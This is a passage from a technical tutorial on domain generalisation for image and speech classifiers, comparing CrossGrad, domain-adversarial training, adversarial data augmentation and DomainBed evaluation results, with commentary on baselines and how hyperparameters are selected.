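where z is the score of the correct class, p is its probability, and the sum covers the scores and probabilities of the other classes. As p approaches 1, every pᵢ approaches 0 and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. In attacks, the DLR loss avoids this problem. In CrossGrad, it means that the images whose font the network recognises most confidently change the least.

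In the shape-and-slant illustration, the raw domain gradient has length 0.142, so a step size of about 3.5 produces a perturbation of length 0.5. Tripling the domain weights to (0, 9) changes none of the domain classifier's decisions, but it shrinks the perturbation at the same step size to 0.004, so the label classifier would in effect be training on two copies of the clean image.

Developers using CrossGrad should therefore record the average length of the perturbations during training, since it may fall as the domain classifier improves. Rescaling each gradient to a fixed length, as in the illustration, would prevent this decline. Shankar and colleagues chose ranges of ε that gave CrossGrad and its main competitor perturbations of similar ℓ∞ size, which makes the comparison fairer, but the size can still vary from image to image.

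### Removing domain information instead

The usual alternative when Shankar and colleagues developed CrossGrad was to train a network whose internal features contain no information about the domain. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, did this with three connected parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a row of numbers, a label predictor uses these to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses the same numbers to predict the domain. With weights θ_f, θ_y and θ_d, label loss L, domain loss D and learning rate μ, the updates are:

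```
θ_f ← θ_f − μ·(gradient of L − λ·gradient of D, with respect to θ_f)
θ_y ← θ_y − μ·(gradient of L with respect to θ_y)
θ_d ← θ_d − μ·λ·(gradient of D with respect to θ_d)
```

The label predictor and the domain classifier each lower their own loss. The minus sign in front of λ makes the feature extractor lower the label loss but raise the domain loss, so it learns features from which the domain is hard to identify. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier can implement this. It leaves values unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass.

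A domain-adversarial network uses the domain classifier's gradient to change the feature extractor's weights, while CrossGrad uses it to change the training images. CrossGrad's label classifier can still use domain information.

Ganin and colleagues designed their method for domain adaptation. They demonstrated it on a source domain of 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents and a target domain of 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network classified the source points accurately but made errors on the target points, while the domain-adversarial network classified both sets perfectly.

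The method rests on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error on the target domain by the sum of three terms: the error on the source domain, half of a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Making source and target features indistinguishable lowers the second term.

In domain generalisation there are no target data, so the network can only make the training domains resemble one another. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, point out that the original argument no longer applies, because the bound it relies on does not include the differences between training domains. A newer bound includes both the largest difference between any two training domains and the distance from the target to the nearest member of a set of distributions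 built around the training domains. Making the training domains more alike reduces this difference, but it can also shrink the set and leave the target further away. Sicilia and colleagues added a step that keeps the training domains diverse, which improved accuracy in their experiments.

Matching features can also directly harm accuracy when the domains have different proportions of each label. Suppose half of the patients in one hospital have a disease, and a tenth of those in another do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them will diagnose the same share of patients in each. Its error rates in the two hospitals must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Sicilia and colleagues cite a general proof of this kind of conflict.

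Shankar and colleagues raised a different objection, that the early layers could learn a separate rule for each training font and output only the letter scores. The domain classifier could not identify the font from those scores, and the label loss on the training fonts would be low, but the network would have no rule for a new font.

Removing domain information may also discard useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that fewer and fewer features qualify when they must be the same across more domains. For example, a feature that predicts the label well in four hospitals out of five could be lost because it behaves differently in the fifth. In the model of Piratla and colleagues, no feature qualifies because the noise varies.

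### Accuracy on four tasks

Shankar and colleagues compared CrossGrad with a baseline, domain-adversarial networks and a method they call LabelGrad, which perturbs inputs along the gradient of the label loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. They measured accuracy on unperturbed inputs from domains that were in neither the training nor the validation data. They ran no attacks on the trained networks, so they did not measure robust accuracy, even for LabelGrad.

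The four tasks were:

- characters in 109 fonts, with two to eighteen randomly rotated and noisy images of each character in each font
- 111 handwritten characters of the Devanagari script, used for Hindi and Nepali, by 74 writers
- MNIST digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with the 15-degree images held out for testing
- 12 spoken commands, with 100 speakers in the training data.

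| Task | Baseline | Domain-adversarial network | LabelGrad | CrossGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Handwriting | 82.5% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Speech | 72.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 73.5% |

CrossGrad came first on all four tasks. Its largest lead over the baseline was 6.1 points, on handwriting, but LabelGrad achieved more than half of the improvement on fonts, handwriting and MNIST without using the domain labels. CrossGrad's lead over LabelGrad, which better measures what the domain gradient adds, was 1.2, 2.3, 0.8 and 0.8 points. The MNIST baseline is the published result of CCSA, an earlier domain-generalisation method, so that row does not show the gain over standard training.

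The table has no error bars, and Shankar and colleagues do not say how much accuracy varied between training runs. A difference of 0.8 points could be due to chance, although four wins out of four are somewhat more convincing than a single win.

CrossGrad's label classifier also received the estimate of g as an input, an advantage unrelated to the perturbed images. Shankar and colleagues did not test CrossGrad without this input, or LabelGrad with it, so some of CrossGrad's small lead over LabelGrad may come from the domain features rather than from the direction of the perturbation.

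A better network reduced the differences. The results above for fonts and handwriting are for LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. With a small residual network, accuracy was:

| Method | Fonts | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.2% | 91.5% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| LabelGrad | 80.5% | 91.8% |
| CrossGrad | 82.4% | 92.1% |

With the new network, CrossGrad's lead on handwriting fell from 6.1 points to 0.6 over the baseline and from 2.3 to 0.3 over LabelGrad. Changing the network raised the baseline by 9.0 points on handwriting and 11.7 on fonts, more than CrossGrad gained with either network.

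#### More speakers, less gain

If CrossGrad works by filling gaps between the training domains, it should help most when there are few of them. Shankar and colleagues tested this on speech by varying the number of training speakers while keeping the test speakers the same. The table gives the baseline's accuracy and each method's gain or loss in percentage points:

| Training speakers | Baseline | LabelGrad | Domain-adversarial network | CrossGrad |
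|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.2% | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| 100 | 72.6% | +0.1 | −2.2 | +0.9 |
| 200 | 79.1% | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | −0.7 | −3.3 | −0.4 |

With a thousand speakers, CrossGrad's 2.3-point gain turned into a slight loss that was not statistically significant, probably because the training data already included voices similar to most of those in the test. Increasing the number of speakers from 40 to 100 raised the baseline by 10.4 points, so a developer who can record more people should do that before trying CrossGrad.

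#### Interpolating between rotations

The effect of the perturbations is easier to see with the rotated digits, because the domain feature is a single known number, the rotation angle. In a two-dimensional plot of g, images rotated by 45 degrees lay between those rotated by 30 and 60, although the domain classifier had learned the angles as unordered categories. After perturbation along the domain gradient, the 45-degree images scattered towards both the 30-degree and 60-degree images.

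This suggests that CrossGrad can cover a missing angle between two training angles but not one beyond them. Shankar and colleagues held out each angle in turn:

| Angle held out | LabelGrad | Domain-adversarial network | CrossGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 89.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| 15° | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| 30° | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 45° | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
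| 75° | 92.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% |

CrossGrad equalled or beat LabelGrad at the four middle angles but lost to it at both extremes, by 1.4 points at 0 degrees and 0.7 at 75. CrossGrad relies on the training domains covering the range of the domain feature, and they don't when an extreme angle is left out of training. Shankar and colleagues explain that the domain gradient then does not point towards the missing angle. Averaged over all six angles, CrossGrad scored 95.3% and LabelGrad 95.2%. The main comparison used only the 15-degree test, where CrossGrad was 0.8 points ahead.

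The losses also occurred where accuracy was lowest and improvement was most needed. Shankar and colleagues suggested combining the two methods in future work. They left open whether the pattern holds for domains that differ in many features at once, such as fonts, or for domains with no natural order.

### Repeated runs with error bars

Piratla's thesis supplies some of the missing error bars. It repeats the handwriting and speech experiments with modified networks and adds a set of handwritten Nepali characters. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by the standard deviation:

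| Training data | Standard training | CrossGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari, 25 writers | 74.5% ± 0.4 | 75.3% ± 0.5 |
| Devanagari, 50 writers | 83.2% ± 0.8 | 83.8% ± 0.3 |
| Devanagari, 76 writers | 85.5% ± 0.7 | 85.5% ± 0.3 |
| Nepali, 27 writers | 83.4% ± 0.4 | 82.6% ± 0.5 |
| Speech, 50 speakers | 72.6% ± 0.1 | 73.3% ± 0.1 |
| Speech, 100 speakers | 80.0% ± 0.1 | 80.4% ± 0.0 |
| Speech, 200 speakers | 86.8% ± 0.3 | 86.9% ± 0.4 |
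| Speech, 1,000 speakers | 90.8% ± 0.2 | 91.2% ± 0.2 |

The gains for 50 and 100 speakers are several times the standard deviation, so they are unlikely to be due to random variation in training. Most of the other differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and CrossGrad did worse than standard training on the Nepali characters.

The gain on handwriting was 6.1 points in the original LeNet experiment but at most 0.8 here. Piratla had added layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer for each input, because it helped every method, including standard training. The two experiments also differ in other details, so it is not clear how much of the drop comes from the stronger baseline. These results do not include LabelGrad, so they do not show whether the domain gradient is better than the label gradient.

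CrossGrad takes small steps so that the label stays unchanged. According to Piratla, this restricts the method to a small neighbourhood around each training example, so it cannot generalise far beyond the training domains. It also needs at least two domains to train the domain classifier, though Volpi and colleagues later developed a related method for data from a single domain.

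## Other ways to generate examples from unseen domains

Other methods avoid CrossGrad's small steps, its need for several labelled domains, or both. Some need only one source domain, while others need several labelled domains or examples of the change the model will face, such as snow or poor lighting.

### One source domain

With a single domain there is nothing for a domain classifier to learn, so the direction of change has to come from the label loss. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the weights that do best on the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the training data:

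minimise over θ: max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of [ the average of L(θ, x, y) over P ],

where P₀ is the training distribution and ρ is the largest distance allowed. The distance D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the examples of one distribution until they match the other. PGD training gives every image its own limit ε. Here all the images share one budget, so one image can stay where it is while another uses twice the average.

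An earlier method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi measured the cost of altering an image by the change in its pixels, because it defended against imperceptible attacks. Volpi and colleagues measure the change in the network's last hidden layer instead. If z(x) is the row of numbers that this layer outputs for image x, the cost of moving x to x′ is ½‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂². A digit and a recoloured copy of it are far apart in pixels but should be close in these features, so the method can make large visible changes at a low cost. Changing a label has infinite cost, so every altered image keeps its original label.

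Searching over all distributions is intractable, so the method replaces the budget ρ with a price γ. The problem then splits into a separate search for each image, for the x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − γ·½‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂².

Suppose the loss rises at a steady rate of 2 along some direction in feature space. With γ = 10, moving a distance a changes the total by 2a − 5a², which is highest at a = 0.2. With γ = 1, the best distance is 2. In the digit experiments, training went as follows:

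1. Update the weights 100 times on the current dataset.
2. Draw images from the dataset and change each one with 15 gradient steps that raise the expression above.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 K times, then train on the whole enlarged dataset.

This method keeps its perturbed images, whereas PGD training discards them after each update. It can use the images from one round as starting points for the next, so the changes can accumulate.

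When γ is large, the search adds roughly ‖∇L‖₂²/(2γ) to the loss, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the features. (The paper's main text prints 1/γ, but its proof gives 1/(2γ).) For cross-entropy loss, ∇L is the difference between the correct class's final-layer weights and the mean of all classes' weights under the predicted probabilities. This gradient shrinks to zero as the network becomes confident in the correct label, so the penalty can fade during training, as the adversarial penalty does in logistic regression.

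#### Gains on distant digits, a loss on similar ones

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on SVHN's house numbers and three other collections. MNIST-M has MNIST digits blended with patches of colour, SYN has computer-generated digits, and USPS has handwritten digits from American postcodes. These are the accuracies with γ = 1:

| Test domain | Standard training | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
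|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% |

Four rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the first three collections and lowered it by 2.1 points on USPS. On USPS, all 44 combinations of γ and K in the study did slightly worse than standard training. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between USPS and MNIST digits, because a search for the worst case does not explore domains so close to the source. They suspect a trade-off between accuracy on near and distant domains.

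The weight γ on the feature penalty had surprisingly little effect. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN was between 30.4% and 34.6% for eleven values of γ from 0.000001 to 10,000, with no clear trend. The number of rounds and gradient steps may therefore limit the changes to the images more than the penalty does. Since the distance to the target domain isn't known in advance, Volpi and colleagues also trained several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident network.

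In a second experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes and scored them by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With training on a motorway at night and testing in a city under five conditions, their method raised the score from 11.7% to 20.5%. They attribute the gain to the standard network's bias towards dark scenes. With training on the city in spring and testing on the motorway, the method lowered the score from 15.8% to 13.5%.

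The procedure does not check that an altered image still matches its label. The features come from the same network that the altered images are meant to mislead, and if that network has not learned to use a particular stroke, erasing the stroke barely changes the features. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, explicitly assume for their own version that the label stays the same as long as the steps are small enough.

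#### Rewarding distance from the source

A penalty on distance keeps the new images close to the old ones, which is a drawback if the aim is to imitate a different domain. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) introduced M-ADA, which adds a reward for leaving the source domain. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the source images. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error indicates how unlike the source an image is. The search then maximises

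label loss − α·(distance in feature space) + β·(rebuilding error).

The last term pushes the image away from the source in pixels, while the middle term holds it close in features.

M-ADA also changes how the classifier learns from the new images. It makes a trial weight update on source images, measures the trial weights' loss on each invented domain, and then updates the original weights to lower the source loss and these losses together. This favours updates on the source that also help elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues compared the result with the method of Volpi and colleagues, again training on 10,000 MNIST digits:

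| Test domain | Standard training | Volpi and colleagues | M-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8% | 35.5% | 42.6% |
| MNIST-M | 52.7% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| SYN | 39.7% | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| USPS | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.5% |

The earlier method no longer does worse than standard training on USPS. It scored about 77% in both studies, but standard training scored two points lower in this study than in the earlier one, so the original drop may be partly due to an unusually good baseline. The gains on USPS are still far smaller than those on the other collections.

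Removing the reward for distance lowered M-ADA's average accuracy by 4.1 points, whereas removing the feature penalty, which is supposed to preserve the label, lowered it by only 0.8. Accuracy peaked with three invented domains and fell as Qiao and colleagues added more, and it also fell slightly when they raised β above 2,000. They think the new domains had then moved too far from the source. The 2021 version by Peng and colleagues perturbs the network's features and the labels together, and uses uncertainty estimates to guide the changes.

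### Several labelled domains

A developer with several labelled domains can train a domain classifier, as CrossGrad does, and use it to train an image generator. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*, call this method DDAIG. They argue that CrossGrad's perturbations look like fine noise and are too subtle to represent a new drawing style. Their generator T is a convolutional network that produces a visible change for each image:

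x̃ = x + λ·T(x).

Each output of T lies between −1 and 1, so λ is the largest change to any pixel value. For every batch, the program:

1. updates the generator to lower the label loss minus the domain loss on x̃
2. updates the label classifier on the original and transformed images, with equal weight
3. updates the domain classifier on the original images only.

The generator therefore learns to produce images that the label classifier classifies correctly but the domain classifier does not. Volpi and colleagues instead generate images that raise the label loss. The label classifier trains only on real images at first, for three epochs in one experiment, because the generator's early images are unreliable.

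With more than two domains, fooling the domain classifier could simply mean turning a sketch into a cartoon. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does not happen, because raising the domain loss pushes the image towards all the other domains equally. The push is equal only if the classifier assigns those domains equal probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to each other domain's score equals that domain's probability, so if a sketch is given a 9% chance of being a cartoon and a 1% chance of being a photograph, the push towards cartoons is nine times as strong. Nevertheless, in a two-dimensional plot of the domain classifier's features, the transformed images fell between the existing domains and did not overlap them.

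Zhou and colleagues trained on all but one of the domains in each benchmark and tested on the one left out. Digits-DG consists of MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Average accuracy over five runs was:

| Benchmark | Standard training | CrossGrad | DDAIG |
|---|---|---|---|
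| Digits-DG | 73.7% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| PACS | 79.5% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| Office-Home | 64.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |

The figure for Digits-DG is probably too favourable. It combines the best result for each test domain, using four different values of λ that range from 0.1 for SVHN to 0.7 for MNIST-M. A developer with no data from the new domain could not choose λ this way. The best single value of λ averages 76.8%, which would cut the lead over CrossGrad from 1.8 points to 1.0.

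A generator can also make changes that are hard to produce by adding a gradient to the pixels. Zhou and colleagues placed a spatial transformer, a module that can rotate or stretch an image, in front of the generator. They trained on the three other digit collections and tested on MNIST digits rotated by 40 degrees. The training domains did not differ from one another by rotation. Accuracy was 45.6% for CrossGrad, 54.1% for the generator alone and 61.1% for the generator with the spatial transformer.

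The label classifier is the only safeguard against transformations that change an image's class, and it can be wrong. The generator could also lower the label loss by adding a pattern that the classifier associates with the class, much as in label leaking. Training on the transformed images alone gave an average accuracy of 72.9%, slightly worse than standard training, so they help only when added to the real images.

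### Examples of the variation itself

Sometimes the developer knows what will change. A car's camera will encounter snow, for example, and pictures of snowy streets are easy to find. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use such knowledge to replace the pixel perturbation with a function G(x, δ), which applies the change to image x with settings δ. The training problem becomes

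minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ].

If G(x, δ) = x + δ and the norm of δ is limited, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotation, δ is an angle and G is a known formula. There is no formula for snow, so Robey and colleagues train an image-translation network called MUNIT on two sets of unlabelled pictures, one with snow and one without. The two sets need not show the same scenes. MUNIT learns to separate an image's content from its conditions, and δ is a vector of two to eight numbers that describes the conditions, so changing δ can turn light snow into a blizzard.

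They tried three ways of using G. The first draws several random settings for each batch, keeps the set with the highest total loss and trains on the result. The second uses gradient ascent on the loss with respect to δ, as PGD does for pixels. The third trains on all the random draws, whatever their loss. All three also train on the original images.

For one experiment, they used photographs of traffic signs with snow graded from 0 (none) to 5 (a full blizzard). They trained G on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, then trained the classifier on labelled images from level 0, using the worst of ten random draws. The two comparison methods had an advantage, since they trained on labelled images from both levels:

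| Training | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.5% | 74.8% | 60.9% |
| PGD | 82.9% | 77.3% | 61.8% |
| Learned model of snow | 88.0% | 77.8% | 70.7% |

The lead over standard training grew from 1.5 points at level 3 to 9.8 at level 5, even though G had never received images with that much snow. A model of snow trained on ordinary photographs could also be reused for traffic signs, where it raised accuracy on snowy images from 52.0% to 62.2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the approach again, on the grounds that research on adversarial robustness had not yet studied natural variation thoroughly.

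Robey and colleagues' comparison with AugMix, a method that mixes several standard image transformations, is less convincing. They report AugMix accuracies of 0.6% to 1.1% on photographs with artificial snow, reduced contrast or altered brightness. Random guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%, so these AugMix runs evidently failed. On fog, where AugMix worked, it reached 29.1% accuracy, compared with 24.6% for the learned model.

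The method depends on G's quality. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one MUNIT network at stages from 10 to 4,000 training steps and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced random noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one given standard training. Accuracy then rose as the quality of MUNIT's images improved. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect real conditions. The labels are also correct only if G does not change the image's content.

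#### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

If the developer has the same picture with and without the change, a network can learn the change directly. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a conditional variational autoencoder on such pairs. An encoder compresses the difference between the two pictures into a short code z, and a decoder g rebuilds the changed picture from the original and the code. The perturbation set for an image x is then

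S(x) = all images g(z, x) with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε,

after scaling the codes to a standard range. The limit ε applies to the code, so a small step in z can alter every pixel. PGD works as before, except that it follows the gradient with respect to z.

Wong and Kolter say that such a set should contain a close match for every real changed picture, so that training does not miss any, and that random draws from it should often produce realistic changes. They proved that training the autoencoder well enough achieves both, but they note that real autoencoders may not reach the theorem's limits.

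They taught one autoencoder 12 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, including blur, fog and pixelation, and then trained classifiers with it. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on the 12 corruptions and on three corruptions that were not in training. The last column is accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst code with ε = 10.2, a limit that covers three quarters of the real corruptions:

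| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Worst code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| On the worst codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

Searching for the worst code barely changed accuracy on ordinary corrupted images, but it raised accuracy against the attacker by 12.2 points. The attacker draws on the same learned set, so this second measurement would not detect a real corruption that the autoencoder had failed to learn.

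Robey and colleagues found something similar on house numbers with altered brightness. Training on the worst of 20 random settings gave 83.2% accuracy, only 2 points more than training on a single random setting. Searching with five or more gradient steps gave 75.6% to 79.9%. Random sampling generally beat the gradient search, although the gradient search did better in three of seven comparisons on other data. For natural variation, a realistic model of the change seems to matter more than a strong search for the worst case.

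Learned sets can also do worse than real examples. Wong and Kolter repeated their experiment with 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting, where the network had to identify the material at every pixel. On ordinary lighting changes, training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy and training on the worst codes gave 41.7%. Against the strongest attack, training on the worst codes did better, with 35.4% accuracy compared to 27.1% for the real photographs.

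### Newer methods for a single source

Recent work on single-source training has moved away from changing pixels freely. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. One perturbs feature statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of each channel in a hidden layer. These carry much of an image's style, so changing them can alter its colour or texture without changing the arrangement of shapes. The other, AdvST, starts from ordinary transformations, such as rotation or a change of contrast, and searches for the settings that raise the label loss most.

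AdvST keeps the feature penalty of Volpi and colleagues but searches only among transformations that a person has chosen. This restriction seems to improve accuracy on unseen domains. In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on one PACS domain at a time and tested on the other three. Average accuracy was 57.8% for standard training, 61.1% for the method of Volpi and colleagues and 67.1% for AdvST.

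Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 69.5%. It uses similar image transformations but also adjusts the learning rate with the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a tiny change to the weights grows or shrinks during training. For example, with a single weight, a loss whose second derivative is 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies a small difference in the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the exponent is above zero, small differences grow and training becomes unstable. They aim for an exponent just below zero, which they call the edge of chaos, because they expect the network to find features there that work in more domains.

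Whenever the exponent rises by Δ, their program multiplies the learning rate by e^(−0.1Δ). Otherwise it leaves the rate unchanged, so the rate can only fall. In the example, lowering the rate to 0.01 brings the exponent to −0.05, and a rate of zero would bring it to zero, but the network would learn nothing. An exponent near zero therefore does not by itself show that training is exploring more widely, and some of the gain may come from a well-timed decline in the learning rate.

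Heidari and colleagues object that, with all such methods, the network does well only if the new domain happens to resemble the altered images. Their method, BiSDG, is designed to make the network adapt to the domain it is given. It builds several artificial domains by applying a fixed group of transformations, such as blur or colour changes, to every source image. A second network, the prompt encoder, takes in a batch of images from one domain and outputs a "prompt", which is two rows of numbers rather than text. These numbers rescale and shift the classifier's features to suit that domain.

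The classifier learns from the source images, with an extra loss term like the one in virtual adversarial training, while the prompt encoder learns to lower the classifier's loss on the artificial domains. Heidari and colleagues keep these goals separate because, with a single joint loss, the prompts could become meaningless and the method would amount to ordinary data augmentation. They report the best results so far on the usual benchmarks. The encoder still learns from hand-designed domains, so a domain shift unlike any of them could produce an unhelpful prompt.

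| Method | Required data | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | One labelled domain | Pixels, to raise the label loss | Little or no gain on domains close to the source |
| M-ADA | One labelled domain | Pixels, with a reward for leaving the source | Invented domains unlike any real one |
| Adversarial style changes | One labelled domain | Feature statistics | No protection against changes of shape |
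| AdvST, with or without Lyapunov guidance | One labelled domain and a list of transformations | Settings of the transformations | A real change missing from the list |
| BiSDG | One labelled domain and groups of transformations | Whole images, and features through prompts | Unhelpful prompts for unfamiliar domains |
| DDAIG | Several labelled domains | Pixels, through a generator | Errors by the label classifier, which is the only check on the label |
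| Model-based training | Labelled images, plus a formula for the change or unlabelled images with and without it | Settings of the change | An unrealistic model of the change |
| Learned perturbation sets | Labelled images, plus pairs with and without the change | A code for the change | Real changes outside the learned set |

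## Testing whether a model generalises to unseen domains

The accuracy figures for CrossGrad and its alternatives come from tests on domains absent from training. Many of the gains are only a point or two, and choosing a method's settings differently can change accuracy by that much.

### Leaving one domain out

With PACS, the tester trains a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons and measures its accuracy on sketches. The tester then repeats this, leaving out each of the other three domains in turn, which gives four accuracies, one for each unseen domain.

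The test domain must share no examples with the training domains, even in altered form. The usual version of rotated MNIST breaks this rule by making every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so a network tested at 15 degrees has already trained on the same digits at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as a leak of test data and gives each angle its own digits.

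The tester also has to choose settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the perturbation, without looking at the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two ways to do this:

- Hold back some images from every training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the missing domains, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the training and test domains are samples from one larger population.

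If there are many domains, the tester can reserve some for validation. Piratla and colleagues trained on up to 76 writers of Devanagari, chose settings on another 10 and tested on another 20.

Results also vary with the initial weights, the split of the data and the settings tried in the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times, making all these random choices again each time. If they had repeated only the final training runs, a method could have won because of one lucky search.

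Finally, a good average can hide low accuracy on one domain. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, DynMoE averaged 85.2% accuracy on PACS, against 83.8% for standard training. But DynMoE scored 71.7% on sketches, while standard training scored at least 76.0% on every domain. A developer who cannot predict which domain the model will face might reasonably prefer standard training.

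### An apparent gain from the test domain

Suppose a tester tries three settings for standard training and three for a new method, and measures accuracy both on validation images from the training domains and on the test domain:

| Settings | Standard, validation | Standard, test | New method, validation | New method, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 91% | 69% |
| B | 89% | 73% | 89% | 72% |
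| C | 87% | 68% | 88% | 66% |

If the tester chooses settings on the validation images, both methods use setting A, and the new method scores 69% on the test domain against 70% for standard training. If the tester chooses settings on the test domain, both methods use setting B, and the new method scores 72% against 73%. But if the tester tunes the new method on the test domain and standard training on the validation images, the new method appears two points better, at 72% against 70%.

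Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results show how a comparison can mislead when only one method's settings are chosen on the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. With settings chosen on the test domain, it averaged 69.2% over seven datasets, 2.2 points above standard training with settings chosen on validation images. When both methods used validation images, IRM averaged 66.0% and standard training 67.0%. When both used the test domain, IRM led by 0.3 points, but only because of its result on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged 1.8 points less than standard training.

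### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules. Its first version contains seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain
- Rotated MNIST, with six angles
- PACS and Office-Home, which the DDAIG study also used
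- VLCS, with photographs from four collections
- Terra Incognita, with wild animals photographed at four locations
- DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles.

They compared standard training with eight specialised methods. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and applied three selection rules: the two described above and selection on the test domain. They did not consider the third rule a valid test, but it indicates how much improving selection could help. In all, they trained 45,900 networks. They used a ResNet-50 with ordinary augmentation, such as random crops, flips and colour changes, on all but the two MNIST datasets.

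The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for standard training and five of the other methods. CORAL and MMD, like domain-adversarial networks, are designed to make the features of different domains similar. This version of Mixup combines pairs of images from different domains.

| Method | Validation images from training domains | Leaving out training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
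| Standard training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat standard training by more than a point under any rule. Standard training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, for example, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for DDAIG. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the reasons were a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, for rotated MNIST, more data. They note that the specialised methods might improve with the same techniques, so the result does not refute the earlier work.

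The first version of DomainBed did not include CrossGrad, but its standard training averaged 98.0% accuracy over the six angles of rotated MNIST, 2.7 points more than CrossGrad in the original study. The lead was largest at the two extremes, at 7.3 points for 0 degrees and 5.3 for 75. DomainBed used far more digit images, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it fits the speech results, where more data also helped more than CrossGrad.

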